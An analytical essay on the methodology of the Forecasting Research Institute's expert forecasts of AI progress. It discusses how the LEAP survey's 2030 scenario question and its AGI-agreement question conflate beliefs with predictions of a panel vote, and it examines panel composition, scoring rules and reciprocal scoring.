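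LEAP has also asked a question it did not plan to resolve, about AI's impact on society by 2040, on the scale that runs up to "the rise of humans". Murphy and colleagues considered the question too subjective to score. They asked panelists for their true beliefs and offered ten $200 prizes for the best explanations.

### Three scenarios for 2030

LEAP's first survey described three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match.

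| Scenario | Software | Household robots |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Can do so in any American home, as fast as most people |
| Rapid | No human freelancer can outperform AI | Can do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing too |

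In December 2030, the institute will ask the panel, or a similar one, which scenario best matches progress to date. The average expert's answers were 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate".

Two voters could agree on every fact about AI in 2030 and still choose different scenarios. Suppose that in 2030 AI keeps producing major mathematical proofs but robots still struggle with dishwashers. The proofs would exceed the slow scenario, where AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems", while the robots would fall short of it. The survey noted that progress might be uneven and asked people to choose the best overall match, so voters would have to decide how much mathematics matters compared with housework.

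Readers also disagree about what the slow scenario means. Murphy and colleagues summarise it as progress levelling off near its 2025 level. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum considers it extremely optimistic, pointing out that Metaculus's median date for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, after the scenario's deadline. There is no lower option, so a voter who sees hardly any progress by 2030 must choose "slow". The forecasters' 28% therefore includes votes they expect from people who think AI has fallen short of all three scenarios.

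### What does an answer of 23% mean?

Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. Following up an objection by another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, the blogger titotal pointed out that the survey had not asked for that chance. A footnote in the report described the answers differently, but also wrongly, as probabilities that the panel would choose each scenario.

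Suppose an expert believes that progress has a 23% chance of being rapid. They also think that the panel will choose "rapid" as its most common answer 90% of the time if progress is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance that "rapid" wins the vote is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36.

An honest expert who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance would answer 36% if asked how likely it is to win the panel's vote. The answer would exceed 23% even if the panel were unbiased. If the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, the expert would answer 28%.

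The survey asked for a percentage of panelists instead. In titotal's example, the panel has 57 members. Suppose 51 of them would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 11 would choose it otherwise. The expert's average expectation is 0.23 × 51 + 0.77 × 11, or about 20 people, which is 35% of the panel. This is the best answer under squared error, which LEAP uses for single estimates. Under absolute error, the best answer is the median, which is 11 people, or roughly 20%. (The post gives the two head counts as 49 and 13, but its results of 35% and 20% fit 51 and 11.)

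The same belief can therefore lead to an answer of 20%, 35% or 36%, depending on the question and the scoring rule. The reverse problem matters more to readers, who see the answer and want to know the belief. If a share a of the panel would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and a share b would choose it otherwise, someone who believes p should answer

b + (a − b)p

under squared error. The table works backwards from an answer of 23%. Like titotal's example, it treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one.

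| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress isn't rapid | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |

The institute's original description was correct for an expert who expected the panel to be unanimous and right. For other experts who understood the question, the belief could easily have been as low as 4% or as high as 33%.

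Many panelists may not have understood the question. It took up three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to forecast. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said in a forum comment that they had misread it. If some people gave their own probability of rapid progress and others predicted the vote, the average of 23% mixes two quantities that no formula can separate.

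### The correction and the defence

After discussions with titotal, the institute corrected the three passages in the report that described the result. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This wording matches the question, but it is less useful to a reader who wants to know how likely rapid progress is.

In its defence, the institute told titotal that it wants to measure how accurate its forecasters are, that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and that a vote at least provides a number to score against. These are good reasons to ask about the vote, but they don't explain why the survey couldn't also ask for the probability of rapid progress. The institute is willing to ask for beliefs it can't score, as it did in LEAP's question about AI's impact by 2040.

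Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that predicting the vote can be useful when a forecaster has fixed opinions. If Bob will say that progress was rapid whatever happens, the institute can ask him what other experts will say and reward him for accuracy. titotal replies that one number can't separate a forecaster's own view of progress from their prediction of the panel's answers. A forecaster who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress has a 50% chance and the panel will recognise it, or that the panel will answer at random.

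The third argument was that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, so an error in one question had little effect on them. titotal accepts this but still considers the question important, because it was one of only a few in the report about AI progress in general and readers often quote a single figure.

**titotal proposes asking forecasters separately what they believe and how they expect the panel to vote.** They would first give their own probability for each scenario, then the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice. They could also estimate what share of the panel would agree with them if progress turned out to be rapid, moderate or slow. titotal says the last two questions could be scored, and the first would show what people believe.

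The institute could score the question about the most common choice as soon as it counted the votes. The question about agreement is harder to score because it depends on whether progress really was rapid. In 2030, the institute could ask each forecaster which scenario they thought had happened and score only the matching answer, but forecasters could then choose whichever scenario gave them the best score. It would be safer to leave the agreement question unscored too and use it to interpret the others. An expert who gave rapid progress a 23% chance and "rapid" a 36% chance of winning the vote would have shown how much they distrusted the panel.

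Forecasters who later vote also have a small conflict of interest. Suppose a panelist forecast a 23% share for "rapid" and about 40% of the other panelists vote for it. On a panel of 339, voting against "rapid" rather than for it lowers the share by 0.3 percentage points, which reduces the panelist's squared error by about 3%. One vote hardly matters, but everyone who forecast a low share has the same incentive. An outside panel would avoid this problem.

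### The same scenarios in an economics survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey, similarly asked economists and others which of the three scenarios a panel of experts would judge the best match for 2030. It reported the answers as the average probability that each scenario would most closely describe the real world. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0% and superforecasters 12.6%.

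If respondents thought the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, those answers would correspond to beliefs of about 5% and 3%. But respondents may have ignored the panel and given their own views, since the instructions also asked them to choose the scenario that best represented their views. The survey began in October 2025, before titotal published the criticism.

The wording could also affect one of the paper's main findings. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI will become. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another gives it 60%. If both expect the panel to be wrong one time in ten, they should answer 18% and 58%. The gap would shrink from 50 points to 40, making disagreement about capabilities look smaller than it is. An effect of this size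 probably wouldn't overturn the finding, but asking directly about AI progress would have avoided the problem.

### When will most panelists agree that AGI exists?

In its spring 2026 question about AGI, LEAP also asked for the chance that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, in which year. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert put the chance at 80% and, assuming it happens, gave an even-odds year of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with an even-odds year of 2047.

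A heading in the institute's post gave 2050 as the median date for AGI without stating the condition. Someone who held exactly the median views would give agreement by 2050 only a 40% chance overall. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The conditional chance is 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in about 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between those dates.

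There may be no single expert who holds all the median views, so the 40% may not be the median expert's overall forecast. The table shows three imaginary experts.

| Expert | Chance of agreement before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Second | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Third | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median overall forecast is 25%. With other answers, it could be higher than 40%. The two methods give the same result if the experts rank in the same order on both questions, with those most confident of agreement before 2100 also giving the highest chance of its happening by 2050. This is probably roughly true, because anyone who expects fast progress should give high answers to both. So 40% and 2057 are reasonable estimates, but the institute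 has the individual answers and could calculate the exact figures.

**The question is whether a majority of the panel will say yes, which is better than asking what share will.** Suppose again that 90% of the panel would say yes if AGI existed and 20% would say yes if it didn't. A forecaster who gives AGI a 23% chance should predict an average share of 36%. But the majority would be right in both cases, so the forecaster should give a majority "yes" a 23% chance, the same chance they give AGI. A majority vote is still right when some panelists are wrong, as long as they are fewer than half.

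The dates still refer to the panel's agreement, which could come years after AGI does. If panelists need three years to be convinced, a forecaster who expects AGI in 2047 should answer 2050. The remaining 20% also includes futures in which AGI arrives but most panelists deny it, perhaps because they think it fails in a few occupations. Someone who thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and that the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it if it does, should answer 81%.

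The institute's post also defines AGI in two ways. The main text compares AI with a professional at the 90th percentile, while a footnote describes a system that beats the best humans at the vast majority of non-physical work. A system better than 95% of lawyers but worse than the best could meet the first standard for legal work and fail the second. Readers who rely on the footnote will think the experts were forecasting something more difficult than they were.

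### Who will vote in 2100?

Karger and colleagues describe LEAP as a three-year panel. It began in June 2025, so even the vote on the 2030 scenarios would come after its planned end. For that vote, the institute promised to recruit a replacement panel if the original was unavailable. The post about the AGI question doesn't explain how anyone will poll the panel for the rest of the century. The experts who answered LEAP's first survey were 37 on average, so few of them are likely to be alive in 2100.

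Successive panels could vote every year until a majority said yes. But the organiser would have to decide who counts as an AI expert in, say, 2060, when the occupations that need experts may be very different. The definition of AGI compares machines with human performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better at their jobs. By 2060, though, few panelists would remember what a good accountant could do in 2025.

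**The mix of experts can decide the result.** The replacement panel for the 2030 vote would be 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% people from industry and 10% economists. The survey described this as the makeup of the current panel. But the 339 experts who took part in the first three surveys were 22% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 22% people from industry and 20% economists.

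Suppose both mixes voted on whether AGI exists, and 65% of computer scientists, 45% of policy specialists, 55% of people from industry and 20% of economists said yes. Although AI would be the same in both cases, the replacement mix would give 52% and the question would resolve "yes", while the mix from the first three surveys would give 47% and forecasters would have to wait at least another year.

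Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of the four groups, so the panel's occupational mix might matter less than who stays on it. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% from the first round to the second. If people who consider AI overrated are more likely to lose interest and leave, the panel will become more likely to say that AGI has arrived.

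The institute could reduce these problems by publishing each group's vote and deciding in advance how to weight the groups. It could also keep asking the same people for as long as possible, so that readers could tell whether a change in the vote came from panelists changing their minds or from a change in who was on the panel.

### Asking one philosopher

The institute had already used a human judge in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages over four months. They worked in teams that wrote up the main arguments for and against their forecasts. The organisers wanted accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

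One question was when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on the dangers of advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists. The table gives the median probabilities at the end of the tournament.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12–15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

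Naming Bostrom as the only judge avoids arguments about who belongs on the panel. Forecasters can also read his writing to estimate how strict he will be. But the answer depends on one person's views, and he is unlikely to be available in 2100.

A survey after the tournament suggests how much the judge or the definition can matter. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. On the Bostrom question, superforecasters who also took this survey had given a median of 21%, even though the deadline was 2050.

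Superforecasters may have expected Bostrom to announce AGI well before machines could replace human labour. But of the 78 superforecasters who answered the later question, at most 31 had answered the one about Bostrom, and people who chose to forecast the Bostrom question may have expected faster progress than the rest. The later survey also offered no reward for accuracy. The comparison shows that neither figure is safe to quote as "the superforecasters' view of AGI", but it can't show how much of the gap comes from having Bostrom as the judge.

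### Four months of argument did not produce a consensus

On most questions in the tournament, superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts. Hadshar reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI. After four months, they were still 25 percentage points apart on whether Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists.

The groups also disagreed when the question didn't depend on Bostrom's opinion. They forecast when a single AI system would pass four tests. One was a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, and another was learning an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median expert said 2046. This suggests that the groups mainly disagreed about AI itself.

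Even a panel can't later settle forecasts of AI-caused extinction, because nobody would be alive to vote if it happened. The tournament used reciprocal scoring for such long-range risks, rewarding people for predicting what other participants would forecast. The scores depend on which group's median people have to predict.

The AGI figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2050 a 45.5% chance. If the organiser scores their report against the experts' median, which is also 45.5%, an honest report has a loss of zero. Against the superforecasters' median of 20.5%, the loss is (0.455 − 0.205)², or about 0.06, and the forecaster would minimise it by reporting 20.5%. A median for both groups combined would depend mostly on how many people the organiser invited from each group.

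Reciprocal scoring relies on careful people arriving at similar answers. The tournament gave people months to compare arguments, but they did not arrive at similar answers about AI. Organisers therefore can't treat one group's median as a neutral stand-in for the truth about long-run AI risk, although the disagreement doesn't show which group was wrong.

### Why score opinions at all?

In a 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments measure the wrong things for existential risk. Policy-makers need to know which long-range scenarios to worry about, which explanations to believe and which precautions would help most. Tournaments mostly reward accuracy on questions that resolve soon, and people have long dismissed these other things as impossible to measure.

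The paper proposes testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgements on all these subjects, as well as their accuracy on questions that resolve. For example, an organiser could ask skilled forecasters how much each of two proposals would reduce the risk from AI, and reward those who best predict their peers' answers. Karger and colleagues argue that even modestly better judgements would be very valuable, because so many lives are at stake.

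The high stakes strengthen the case for careful research on these methods, but they don't show that the methods improve judgement. The stakes would be just as high if scoring led forecasters to repeat a mistaken consensus about AI risk. To show an improvement, researchers would need evidence that people who predict their peers well also judge long-range risks better, and nobody can yet collect that evidence for extinction.

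A more practical argument for consensus scoring is that policy-makers will consult experts anyway. If the alternative is a survey that doesn't reward careful thought, a consensus score may at least lead people to read the other side's arguments. The risk of distortion is much smaller if organisers ask separate questions, as titotal suggests for LEAP. A forecaster could state their own probability of AI-caused extinction without being scored on it, then predict the superforecasters' and experts' medians for a reward. Someone who thought both groups were wrong could say so without losing money, and readers would see whether people who rejected a group's view could predict it accurately.
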